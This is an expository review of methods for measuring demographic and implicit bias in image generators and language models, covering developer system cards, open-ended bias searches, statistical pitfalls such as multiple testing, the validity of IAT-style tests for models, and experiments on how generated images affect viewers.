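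One of the test's examples is odd because OpenAI expects "A stereotypical Indian person" to have a predictable appearance, which rewards the model for reproducing a stereotype, though the user requested it. The test also seems to cover only clear cases. A surgeon in 1950s London was probably a man, but not certainly, so neither 0% nor 50% women would be right. Evaluators would need a baseline from the period for such prompts, and historical workforce figures are often incomplete.

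### What developers now publish

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI called heterogeneity and entropy key metrics for its future progress. Neither metric appears in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, or its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September. Both cards report results on prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke pictures that break its rules, but not demographic defaults. In the September tests, the main 2.5 model would have shown users a prohibited picture for 1.09% of the prompts, which covered categories including hate, violence and sexual content.

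Google's cards have also come to report less detail. *Imagen 3* gave full distributions in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions an evaluation of representation but gives no results. Its *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports that the video generator appears to favour lighter skin when the prompt doesn't specify race, but gives no figures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) do not report demographic defaults, though all three advertise "historically accurate scenes". Google DeepMind states on its product page for Nano Banana 2, the popular name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, that it evaluates representation, so it may well have newer figures that are not in the cards.

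Without comparable figures, readers of these cards can't tell whether the 46% heterogeneity that OpenAI reported for gender in 2025 has risen or fallen. Academic audits can help somewhat, but they use their own prompts, labels and baselines, so a difference between a 2026 audit and the 2025 addendum may not reflect a change in the models.

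## Finding associations that nobody listed in advance

IMPLICIT-Bench, like most word-pairing and embedding tests, starts from a fixed list of known stereotypes, so it cannot find an association that isn't on the list. A neutral prompt such as "a child running for a bus" doesn't specify the child's race or clothes, the road, or the state of the houses, and a generator may link any of these to any other. To find such links, researchers have asked language models what to look for, compared the vocabulary of large sets of texts, and mapped models' free associations. These methods can find associations that a list would miss, but they also produce many more false alarms.

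### Asking a model what a prompt leaves open

*OpenBias* (2024) describes a search of this kind for image generators. A language model reads a caption and proposes attributes that the caption leaves open, with a question and possible answers for each, such as "What is the child's race?" The generator draws the caption several times, and a vision model answers the question for every picture. Each attribute then gets a score:

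severity = 1 − H

H is the same kind of entropy score that OpenAI used, so a higher severity means less varied answers.

The search turned up yellow trains, Apple laptops, and a Black child in a scene with a dirt road. Only the last association is an obvious cause for concern, and an audit that counted race over all pictures of children could have missed it. The severity score doesn't distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones, because it compares every attribute with equal shares, even train colours, which there is little reason to expect to be equally common. People who looked at the pictures agreed with the software about the most common answer in only 67% of cases.

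Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, compare whole sets of pictures instead. For the prompt "a philosopher", GPT-3 proposed attributes such as culture, gender and facial expression, then wrote explicit prompts for each, including one for a Native American philosopher. Stable Diffusion drew 48 pictures per prompt. A vision model answered questions about them, and software counted the concepts in its answers. The similarity between two sets is

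similarity = sum of the smaller counts / sum of the larger counts

If "man" comes up 40 times in each set, "beard" 20 times in the first only, and "feather" 20 times in the second only, the similarity is 40 / (40 + 20 + 20) = 0.5. If the neutral pictures resemble one explicit version much more than the others, the method counts this as a bias for that attribute.

To check GPT-3's proposals, the researchers showed crowdworkers ten attributes for each of 100 prompts, some proposed by GPT-3 and the rest picked at random. The workers accepted 90% of GPT-3's proposals. But GPT-3 had proposed only 54% of the attributes that the workers thought relevant, compared with 87% when the study covered only common societal biases. So GPT-3 was best at suggesting what evaluators already look for. The 54% may be too high, because workers could choose only from the ten attributes shown.

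*MineTheGap* (2025) gives examples of what a proposer can miss. For "A person wears purple and black striped socks", OpenBias proposed only the colour of the socks, which the caption already states, and nothing about the person. Across 200 prompts, it proposed just 19 distinct attributes.

*AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to inspect the pictures directly, without preset categories. Its detection rate reached 98.7% for one class of biases. However, people had selected the test pictures because they contained the target biases, so the test didn't measure how often the model reports a bias that isn't there.

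### Words that set one group of texts apart

With text, an evaluator can skip the proposals and compare how often each word occurs. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) collected 2,700 descriptions of imagined people from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They treated White people and men as the defaults and looked for words that distinguished each group from one or both.

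A simple ratio of frequencies is unreliable for rare words, since 3 uses against 1 gives the same ratio as 30 against 10. The method therefore adds each word's count in a set of background texts to both sides and divides the difference by its likely error:

difference = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + N − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + N − y₂ − a)]

z = difference / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets of texts, and n₁ and n₂ are the sets' total word counts. The word's count in the background texts is a, and their total word count is N. The difference is a *log-odds ratio*, which is above zero when the word is more typical of the first set. Suppose both sets have 10,000 words and the background has 20,000. A word that appears 30 times in the first set, 10 times in the second and 20 times in the background gets a z of about 2.2. A word with counts of 3, 1 and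 2 gets about 0.7. Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z above 1.96.

The distinctive words included "resilience" for Black women, "petite" for Asian women and "curvaceous" for Latina women. An existing list of stereotypes about Black people was misleading when applied to the same texts. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained more words from the list than its descriptions of Black people did, partly because GPT-3.5 described both groups as tall and athletic.

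Every prompt in this study names a group, so the method needs adapting to test neutral prompts. Researchers could compare texts from two neutral prompts, such as "a nurse" and "a surgeon", to see what a model adds to each job. They could also collect stories from a single neutral prompt, sort them by the gender or likely race the model gave the main character, and compare the words in each set. The sets may be very uneven, though. Shieh and colleagues' stories, for example, include too few star students called Juan for a comparison of vocabulary.

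### Mapping free associations

In a free-association task, people respond to a cue word with the first words that come to mind. A cue such as "doctor" is about as neutral as a prompt can be. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) used existing collections of responses from people and three language models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku), each covering about 12,000 cues. Each cue was presented 100 times and called for three words each time.

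The researchers turned each collection into a network by linking every cue to its responses. A link's weight is the number of times the response occurred, and they dropped links with a weight of 1. To measure what "woman" is associated with, they placed "activation" on that word and let it spread. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights. If "woman" starts with 100 units and has links of weight 30 to "mother" and 20 to "nurse", the three words hold 50, 30 and 20 units after one step. Further steps carry activation to words linked only indirectly to "woman".

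Every word in the network ends up with a value, so an evaluator could list all the words that receive more activation from "woman" than from "man", including words nobody had thought to test. For gender, Abramski and colleagues ran a narrower test on 50 adjectives from an earlier study. All four networks reflected the stereotypes, the human one most strongly.

For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they used every word that had a human rating for pleasantness. Some of the results would probably not have been on a list of familiar prejudices. All three models associated "muslim" with more pleasant words than people did, and they differentiated between sexual orientations, which people hardly did.

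Giving people and models the same task makes the comparison fairer than comparing IAT scores with WEAT scores. But the results can depend on how the researcher scales the activation values. With one common method, people associated all eight emotions tested, including joy and sadness, more strongly with Republicans than with Democrats. With another, they associated joy more with Democrats and sadness more with Republicans. Abramski and colleagues openly state that they chose the second method because its results fit a theory of emotions better. Because the results influenced the choice of method, they are weak evidence for the theory or for the bias.

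### Changing the scene

Some associations may appear only in particular situations, which a prompt like "a photo of a judge" doesn't provide. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, had ChatGPT-4o write 80 short scenes about pastors, rappers, judges and poets, without names or demographic details, and then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men, and the only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival". Women appeared in the background of 60 pictures and non-white people in the background of 25.

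Ferreira had expected longer prompts to produce more variation, and suggests that their complexity instead bypassed OpenAI's measures for producing varied people. That is possible, but Ferreira didn't give the same system short prompts for comparison. Ferreira also requested pictures in batches of ten, and notes that repeating a task within one conversation makes the system worse at balancing demographics. The festival poet is a single picture labelled by one person, so it is only a lead. An evaluator could follow it up by generating a hundred pictures of poets at cultural festivals and a hundred of poets at book fairs.

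In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) prompted four open image generators for people in 92 roles, first with no setting, then in places and activities that suit the role, and then in unrelated ones. GPT-5-mini labelled 30 attributes in each of the 66,240 pictures. For clothing, objects and activities, it wrote its own descriptions instead of choosing from a list.

Gender hardly depended on the setting. Across all settings combined, at least 98% of dancers were women and at least 94% of mechanics were men in every generator. The summary scores for other attributes are harder to interpret. Kolli and colleagues report that pictures became more uniform in unrelated settings, with the score for all roles pooled rising from 0.452 to 0.499 on the same scale as OpenBias's severity score. When they scored each role separately and averaged the results, uniformity fell from 0.724 to 0.694.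 Unrelated settings made different roles look more alike, but on average they didn't make pictures of the same role more alike.

They also report that 93.3% of the links between roles and labels didn't change significantly when they reworded the prompts or swapped similar settings. But the average label appeared in only about 1.2% of the pictures from plain prompts, and a test can rarely detect a change in something so uncommon. Camera labels, which averaged 23.5%, were stable in only 64.9% of cases. The overall figure may therefore be high more because most labels are rare than because they are stable.

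### Two hundred tests, ten false alarms

A difference usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. An evaluator who tests 200 associations, none of them real, should expect about ten false alarms (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99.99% (1 − 0.95^200).

Open searches can easily involve more than 200 tests. In *Open-DeBias* (2025), a language model identified an average of nine categories of bias per caption, so 100 captions would give about 900 tests and, at a 5% error rate, about 45 false alarms. Kolli and colleagues evaluated 96,310 labels, and the same error rate on that many tests would give about 4,800 false alarms.

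Scores without a significance test have the same problem. With 20 pictures and ten equally likely answers, OpenBias's formula gives an average severity of about 0.1 by chance, and the highest of 200 such scores would be well above that.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00025, which removes nearly all false alarms but also many weak but real associations. The other remedy is to use the first round to find candidates and retest them on fresh outputs. Suppose 20 of the 200 associations are real and each test detects a real one 80% of the time. The first round flags 16 real associations and 9 false ones. Retesting those 25 leaves about 13 real ones and, on average, fewer than one false one.

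Fresh outputs also give a fairer estimate of an association's size, because the associations picked out in the first round tend to be ones that looked larger by chance. This happened with the scenes selected for IMPLICIT-Bench. A stronger check would also reword the prompts and use a different labeller.

### Who decides what is harmful

Retesting can confirm that a generator tends to depict Apple laptops, but it can't show whether that is objectionable. Kolli and colleagues state that calling a pattern a stereotype requires a normative judgement, which their measurements don't provide. Chinchure and colleagues separate "societal biases", such as depicting programmers as male, from "incidental correlations", such as depicting them with glasses. That distinction is debatable, because glasses are part of a familiar stereotype about programmers.

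Software that rates words as positive or negative can't show whether an association is harmful either. It rated none of the main distinctive words in Marked Personas as negative. Cheng and colleagues object to "resilience" because research has linked the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. The word may well be a compliment in a single description, but the objection is stronger when a model uses it mainly for Black women and other women of colour, as these models did.

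Most people making these judgements have been researchers, students and crowdworkers. Members of the group portrayed may recognise connotations that others miss, but they won't all agree, so evaluators should report how much they disagree. The intended use also matters, since a default that hardly matters in a private sketch may matter a good deal in a school textbook. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing gender bias with profiles of different uses, tiered by risk.

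Evaluators should choose the judges and criteria before the search begins, because anyone who looks through several hundred patterns afterwards will probably find a few that support what they already believed.

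## What association scores predict, and which objections to the human test apply to them

An association can hold up on fresh outputs and still not matter outside the test. Psychologists have had the same worry about the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for over twenty years, but some of their objections don't carry over directly to machine tests. Researchers can run a test on a language model ten thousand times without fatigue affecting the results, which removes much of one problem with the human test. Another problem is worse for machine tests because nobody has settled what would count as one test-taker.

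### Repeating a test and rewording it

A person's IAT score is a poor guide to that person because a second session often gives a rather different result. With a model, this kind of error is easy to reduce by repeating the test. If a model gives the career words to Ben 70% of the time, 100 runs measure that rate to within about nine percentage points, and 10,000 runs measure it to within one.

High consistency can be misleading. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological tests given to language models, discusses temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, but that setting may be the least like ordinary use. Lin is more worried about changes to a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. In one study in the review, relabelling "Case 1"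 and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

In *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) had six models write "comedy" or "tragedy" after each of 5,000 common English nouns and verbs, then do it again with the words shuffled, both times at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 74% to 86% of the words got the same label twice, compared with about half if labels were chosen at random.

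The objection that scores are unstable therefore applies to changes in wording and order, but hardly at all to repeating the same prompt. Averaging over many wordings helps, much as averaging eight IATs did, but someone has to choose which wordings to include. A new version of the model may also respond differently, so evaluators have to test reliability again.

Unstable scores also limit prediction. Even against a perfect measure of behaviour, the highest correlation we can expect from a test is the square root of its reliability. The IAT's reliability of .50 gives a ceiling of about .71, and a word test whose scores correlated at .50 across wordings would have the same ceiling. A weak correlation between scores and behaviour may therefore mean only that the test is noisy.

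### What counts as one individual

IAT researchers correlate each person's score with the same person's behaviour. In tests of generative models, the "individual" could be a single reply, a conversation, a prompt, a persona or a whole model. Lin warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 participants, because this makes the margins of error far too small.

The standard correction for clustered data shows how much too small:

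effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of replies, m is the number of replies per prompt, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs ten prompts 100 times each and ρ is 0.2. The 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. A million runs of the same ten prompts would only raise that to 50, so the evaluator needs more prompts.

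*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends choosing the unit of analysis before the experiment. The sample is the set of prompts for a claim about one model, and the set of models for a claim that models with high scores behave worse. The studies described below have at most 24 models, which aren't fully independent because they have probably learned from much of the same text.

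The IAT has no real counterpart to this problem. Psychologists disagree about what a score measures, but they know whose score it is.

### What the score is supposed to measure

The dispute over whether the IAT measures a hidden attitude, an ordinary attitude or a person's surroundings also applies to models, where the more basic question is whether there is any attitude to measure. Lin's review draws on a causal theory of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Most psychologists would grant that people have attitudes of some kind, but for a language model evaluators need evidence that both conditions hold. A test's record with human participants doesn't provide that evidence.

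One way to answer these objections is to make a narrower claim. Wallach and colleagues, in their paper on evaluation as social-science measurement, ask evaluators to turn a broad background concept into an explicit definition, called a systematized concept, before building a test. "How often GPT-4 gives career words to Ben when it has to choose" is a concept of this kind, and the word test measures it almost by definition. "GPT-4 is implicitly biased" is a much larger claim, and it would have to pass further checks that Jacobs and Wallach describe, such as whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether it also picks up something else (discriminant validity). The pairing of "black" with unpleasant words does badly on the second check, because the words' meanings as colours can produce the same score.

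There is some evidence that word scores agree with direct ratings. Oldenhof and colleagues, who tested associations with Dutch street language, also gave their models a rating task that openly named the language varieties and ethnic categories. Across models and conditions, the ratings correlated with the word scores at .58, and at .67 when the word test also named the categories. The researchers note that the higher figure may partly reflect the greater similarity between the tasks. This agreement supports the word score as a measure of association, but it also weakens the idea that the score reveals something hidden, since direct questions bring out a related pattern.

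Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found a correlation in the opposite direction. They asked 11 models how strongly they intended to sort words without bias, then had them do the sorting in the same conversation. The correlation was -0.59, so stronger statements of intent went with more stereotyped sorting. The two findings are compatible because one questionnaire was about associations and the other was about intentions to avoid them.

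Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the negative correlation is to be expected, citing research on people who try to suppress their biases. This is debatable, because they had included the sorting task as a negative control, where stated intentions shouldn't predict behaviour, and -0.59 is far from zero. Each model's correlation also comes from about 54 observations of that model under different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts, so it reflects the effects of changing a model's settings and can't show which models are more biased.

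### Relative scores and absolute levels

The objection that an IAT score is only a comparison applies in full to the word test and to the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). With open models, evaluators can at least look behind the comparison. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, give a model the words "These words are associated: man and" and read off the probability that the next word is "math", "poetry" or any other word on a list. They then calculate

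relative association = probability of one word / sum of the probabilities of all the listed words

If the list contains only "math" and "poetry", with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, their relative associations are 0.67 and 0.33. Probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001 would give the same scores, although the model would then hardly ever produce either word.

Hodel and colleagues regard relative scoring as an advantage. In their comparison on GPT-2, relative probabilities worked better than absolute ones. That is plausible for tasks that are themselves comparisons, but a relative score can make a small absolute difference look large, as GPT-4's answers about women studying science showed. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can publish both relative and absolute scores, so the objection to relative scoring is easier to answer for an open model than for a person.

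### Control over the answer

The IAT uses response times partly because people find it harder to control how fast they respond than which opinions they report. The word test records only which answer a model gives, so it lacks this protection. Developers can train a model to answer sensitive questions in a particular way, and the score does not separate the effect of that training from the model's underlying associations. Counting the tokens a model uses for reasoning is closer to measuring response time, but few tests do it.

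Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, accepts this about a similar test and advises readers to interpret the scores as explicit associations between meanings. The study also shows that results depend heavily on which answers are permitted. In a pilot about altruism, every model chose the "balanced" option every time, so Andric removed it.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared forced and free answers using Chilean surnames that suggest an elite background. In the forced version, eight models had to divide 100 points among possible outcomes, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. When the models could answer that a surname wasn't enough to go on, four of the eight always did.

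Control over answers is therefore a more serious objection to the word test than to the IAT. Embedding tests mostly avoid this objection because they don't ask for an answer, though further training can also change a model's vectors.

### Biased embeddings and biased applications

The remaining objection to the IAT is that it predicts behaviour weakly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the main test of whether this objection applies to embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, then strengthened or weakened the gender associations by changing the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. For each altered embedding, they recalculated the WEAT score and built an application on it.

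One application did coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other detected hate speech, and the researchers compared its accuracy for tweets aimed at women and at men. They also tested hate speech detection in Spanish, including on tweets about migrants.

WEAT scores did not consistently rise and fall with bias in applications. The two correlated moderately for coreference with word2vec, but not with fastText. For hate speech in English, there was no overall relationship. When the researchers looked at how much of the hate speech the systems caught, the correlation was positive if they had moved the vectors and negative if they had changed the training text. They concluded that nobody should use the WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method works, though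 it is still useful for describing bias in texts.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected a mismatch between the WEAT word lists, some of which were about maths and the arts, and the coreference sentences, which were about jobs. They altered embeddings to produce 45 versions and measured the WEAT with words from the coreference sentences. WEAT scores then correlated with coreference bias at between .83 and .91, compared with between -.22 and .11 for the standard lists.

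Part of this reversal comes from the design. For the matched test, Katô and Miyao also used the job words to alter the embeddings, whereas for the standard lists they used words from those lists. The WEAT with matched words therefore measured the same associations that they had strengthened and weakened. They also varied the embeddings from debiased to heavily biased, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Embeddings in ordinary use may differ much less. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's accuracy was still about 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for stereotypical sentences.

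Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech, where correlations ranged from -.23 to .33 for gender and race. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so the system has to use more than the associations of single words.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence on test material in a language model. An internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* found that the internal measure explained only 2.5% of the variance in that bias when calculated from a different dataset.

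Neither embedding study tested generated text. The applications they tested classify or label text that someone else has written, so the results are only indirect evidence about whom a generative model would make the surgeon in a story.

### Sad words and sad stories

Ma and colleagues did test generated text. They gave each model five words from its own "comedy" and "tragedy" lists and asked for a story that used them. The number of "tragedy" words ranged from none to five, with 100 stories for each number. A judge model rated how tragic each story was, from 1 to 10. Stories were rated more tragic when their prompts contained more "tragedy" words, with correlations above .85.

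The high correlation doesn't show that the score measures something about a particular model, because the words themselves could explain it. The inventory avoids obviously emotional adjectives, but it includes "bullying" and "party", and a story that has to mention bullying will probably be sadder than one that has to mention a party, whichever model writes it. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test whether a model's own labels predict its stories better than another model's or a person's labels do. If all the labels predicted the stories equally well, the correlation would mostly reflect the words. The main analysis also didn't test whether a model with a high "pessimism" score writes sadder stories when nobody supplies the words.

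Hodel and colleagues calculated how strongly one open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, associated 398 words with pleasantness, then asked the same model to rate the words. The association scores correlated with the model's ratings at .73, but ratings that people had given the words in a 1986 study correlated with them at .89. The old human ratings therefore predicted the model's answers better than its own association scores did. This resembles Schimmack's complaint that the IAT has to improve on simpler measures to be worth using.

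Most of the words were unrelated to social groups, so human ratings might be a poorer guide where developers have trained a model to avoid stereotypes, which would be the more interesting case to test.

### Comparing one model with another

Two studies tested whether models with higher association scores also behave differently, which is the link most like an IAT correlation. In Andric's study, 24 models sorted 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest", chose between selfish and generous actions in 17 scenarios, and rated their own altruism. The correlation between the word scores and the choices was .22, with a margin of error from -.19 to .57.

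The word test was unlikely to predict much. Its positive words included "generous" and "selfless" and its negative words included "greedy" and "selfish", so a high score mostly requires knowing what the words mean. The average was 0.87 out of 1, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9, which left little variation to relate to other measures. The number of models is also small. Andric's pilot, with only eight models, had found a correlation of -.63.

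The models' self-ratings were slightly better predictors, with a correlation of .36, but this wasn't statistically significant either. Andric emphasises that the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. That gap is hard to interpret because the self-rating is a position on a seven-point scale and the behaviour figure is a share of choices, so a rating of 77.5% doesn't imply altruistic choices in 77.5% of these scenarios.

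Abdullah X's study addresses social bias more directly. It first measured what the eight models associated with each surname, then had them score 192 invented profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with both an elite and a common surname, with all other evidence unchanged.

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions showed practically no preference. The same was true of four other models. Their decisions for elite and common surnames differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a larger difference. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a detectable preference for elite surnames, which was small, and it had one of the weakest associations.

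Across the eight models, the correlation between associations and decisions was .20. With so few models, the margin of error runs from roughly -.6 to .8, so the correlation is almost uninformative. It could also hardly have been high, because the decision effects barely varied. The stronger evidence is that individual models had large associations and negligible decision effects.

The association may have much more influence when a prompt gives no other details, as with "a doctor". Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence besides the surname, whereas in Bai and colleagues' decision test a model often had only a name or group label.

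### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Score | Outcome | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katô and Miyao, standard lists | WEAT | Coreference errors | 45 altered embeddings | -.22 to .11 |
| Katô and Miyao, matched lists | WEAT | Coreference errors | 45 altered embeddings | .83 to .91 |
| Hodel and colleagues | Pleasantness of words | The model's ratings of the same words | 398 words | .73 |
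| Ma and colleagues | "Comedy" or "tragedy" | Tone of stories using the words | Prompts with different words | above .85 |
| Andric | Words about altruism | Choices in scenarios | 24 models | .22 |
| Abdullah X | Status of surnames | Scores for profiles | 8 models | .20 |

The high correlations come from studies that use the same words in the test and the outcome. This overlap explains much of the pattern but not all of it, since Abdullah X also used the same surnames in both.

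The studies also differ in what they compared. Ma's team and Hodel's compared words or prompts within a model, and words differ greatly in how pleasant they are, while Andric and Abdullah X compared models, which were much more alike. A test can be good at predicting which words will make a story sad but useless for deciding which of two models is more biased. For the same reason, a correlation of .85 across prompts isn't evidence that machine tests predict behaviour better than the IAT, whose correlations of .10 to .27 describe differences between people.

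The objection about weak prediction therefore applies most clearly to using a score to rank models or certify one as safe. It applies less to using a matched test to find where a single model might have a problem.

A more direct study of neutral prompts would take 50 occupations and measure how strongly each of several models associates them with men's and women's names. In separate conversations, the same models would write stories about a person in each occupation. The researchers could then check whether the scores predict which occupations get more female characters and, within each occupation, which models write more of them. They should also check whether the scores predict the characters' genders better than workforce statistics, which are freely available.

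### Effects on people who see the outputs

Even a score that predicted outputs perfectly wouldn't show that the outputs affect anyone, though audits often assume they do. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), for example, argues that generated media can influence how people see the world and so reinforce harmful stereotypes, but its two research questions are about what kind of stereotyped pictures DALL·E 3 and Ideogram produce and how the two generators differ. It measures the skew in the pictures and infers the effect on viewers from other research.

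Some of that research is experimental. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues compared over a million images from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb with billions of words from the same platforms. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", gender associations were stronger in the images. They then randomly assigned participants from a nationally representative US sample of 450 people to search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Those who searched for pictures afterwards held more strongly gendered beliefs about the occupations.

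Random assignment makes this good evidence that the type of search changed people's beliefs. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of a skewed set of pictures, because it compared pictures with text. A photograph of a plumber usually indicates gender, which a written description can leave open. The pictures also came from a search engine, not an image generator.

A second experiment, in *Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* (2025), measured hiring preferences as well as beliefs about who does a job. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had found that online images show women as younger than men in the same occupations, although US census data show no such systematic difference. Among 459 participants, searching for images of occupations strengthened this bias in both beliefs and hiring preferences. A preference stated in an experiment is closer to a hiring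 decision than a belief is, though it may still differ considerably from how people actually hire.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment in which people who saw inclusive sets of AI-generated faces showed less racial and gender bias afterwards, and people who saw non-inclusive sets showed more. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated did not change this pattern. Because the experiment varied the mix of people in the pictures, it is more relevant to image audits than an experiment that compares pictures with text.

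These are measured effects on what people reported or preferred in a study. Claims that a generator's defaults discourage girls from becoming surgeons, or that stories about struggling students harm a pupil called Juan, may be right, but they go beyond these measurements and rely on theories about how the effects of repeated exposure add up over years.

The most useful next experiment for evaluators would vary the share of women among generated surgeons, say from 5% to 20% to 50%, and measure viewers' beliefs some weeks later. That would help show whether halving a skew does half as much good as removing it, or whether a few counterexamples are enough.
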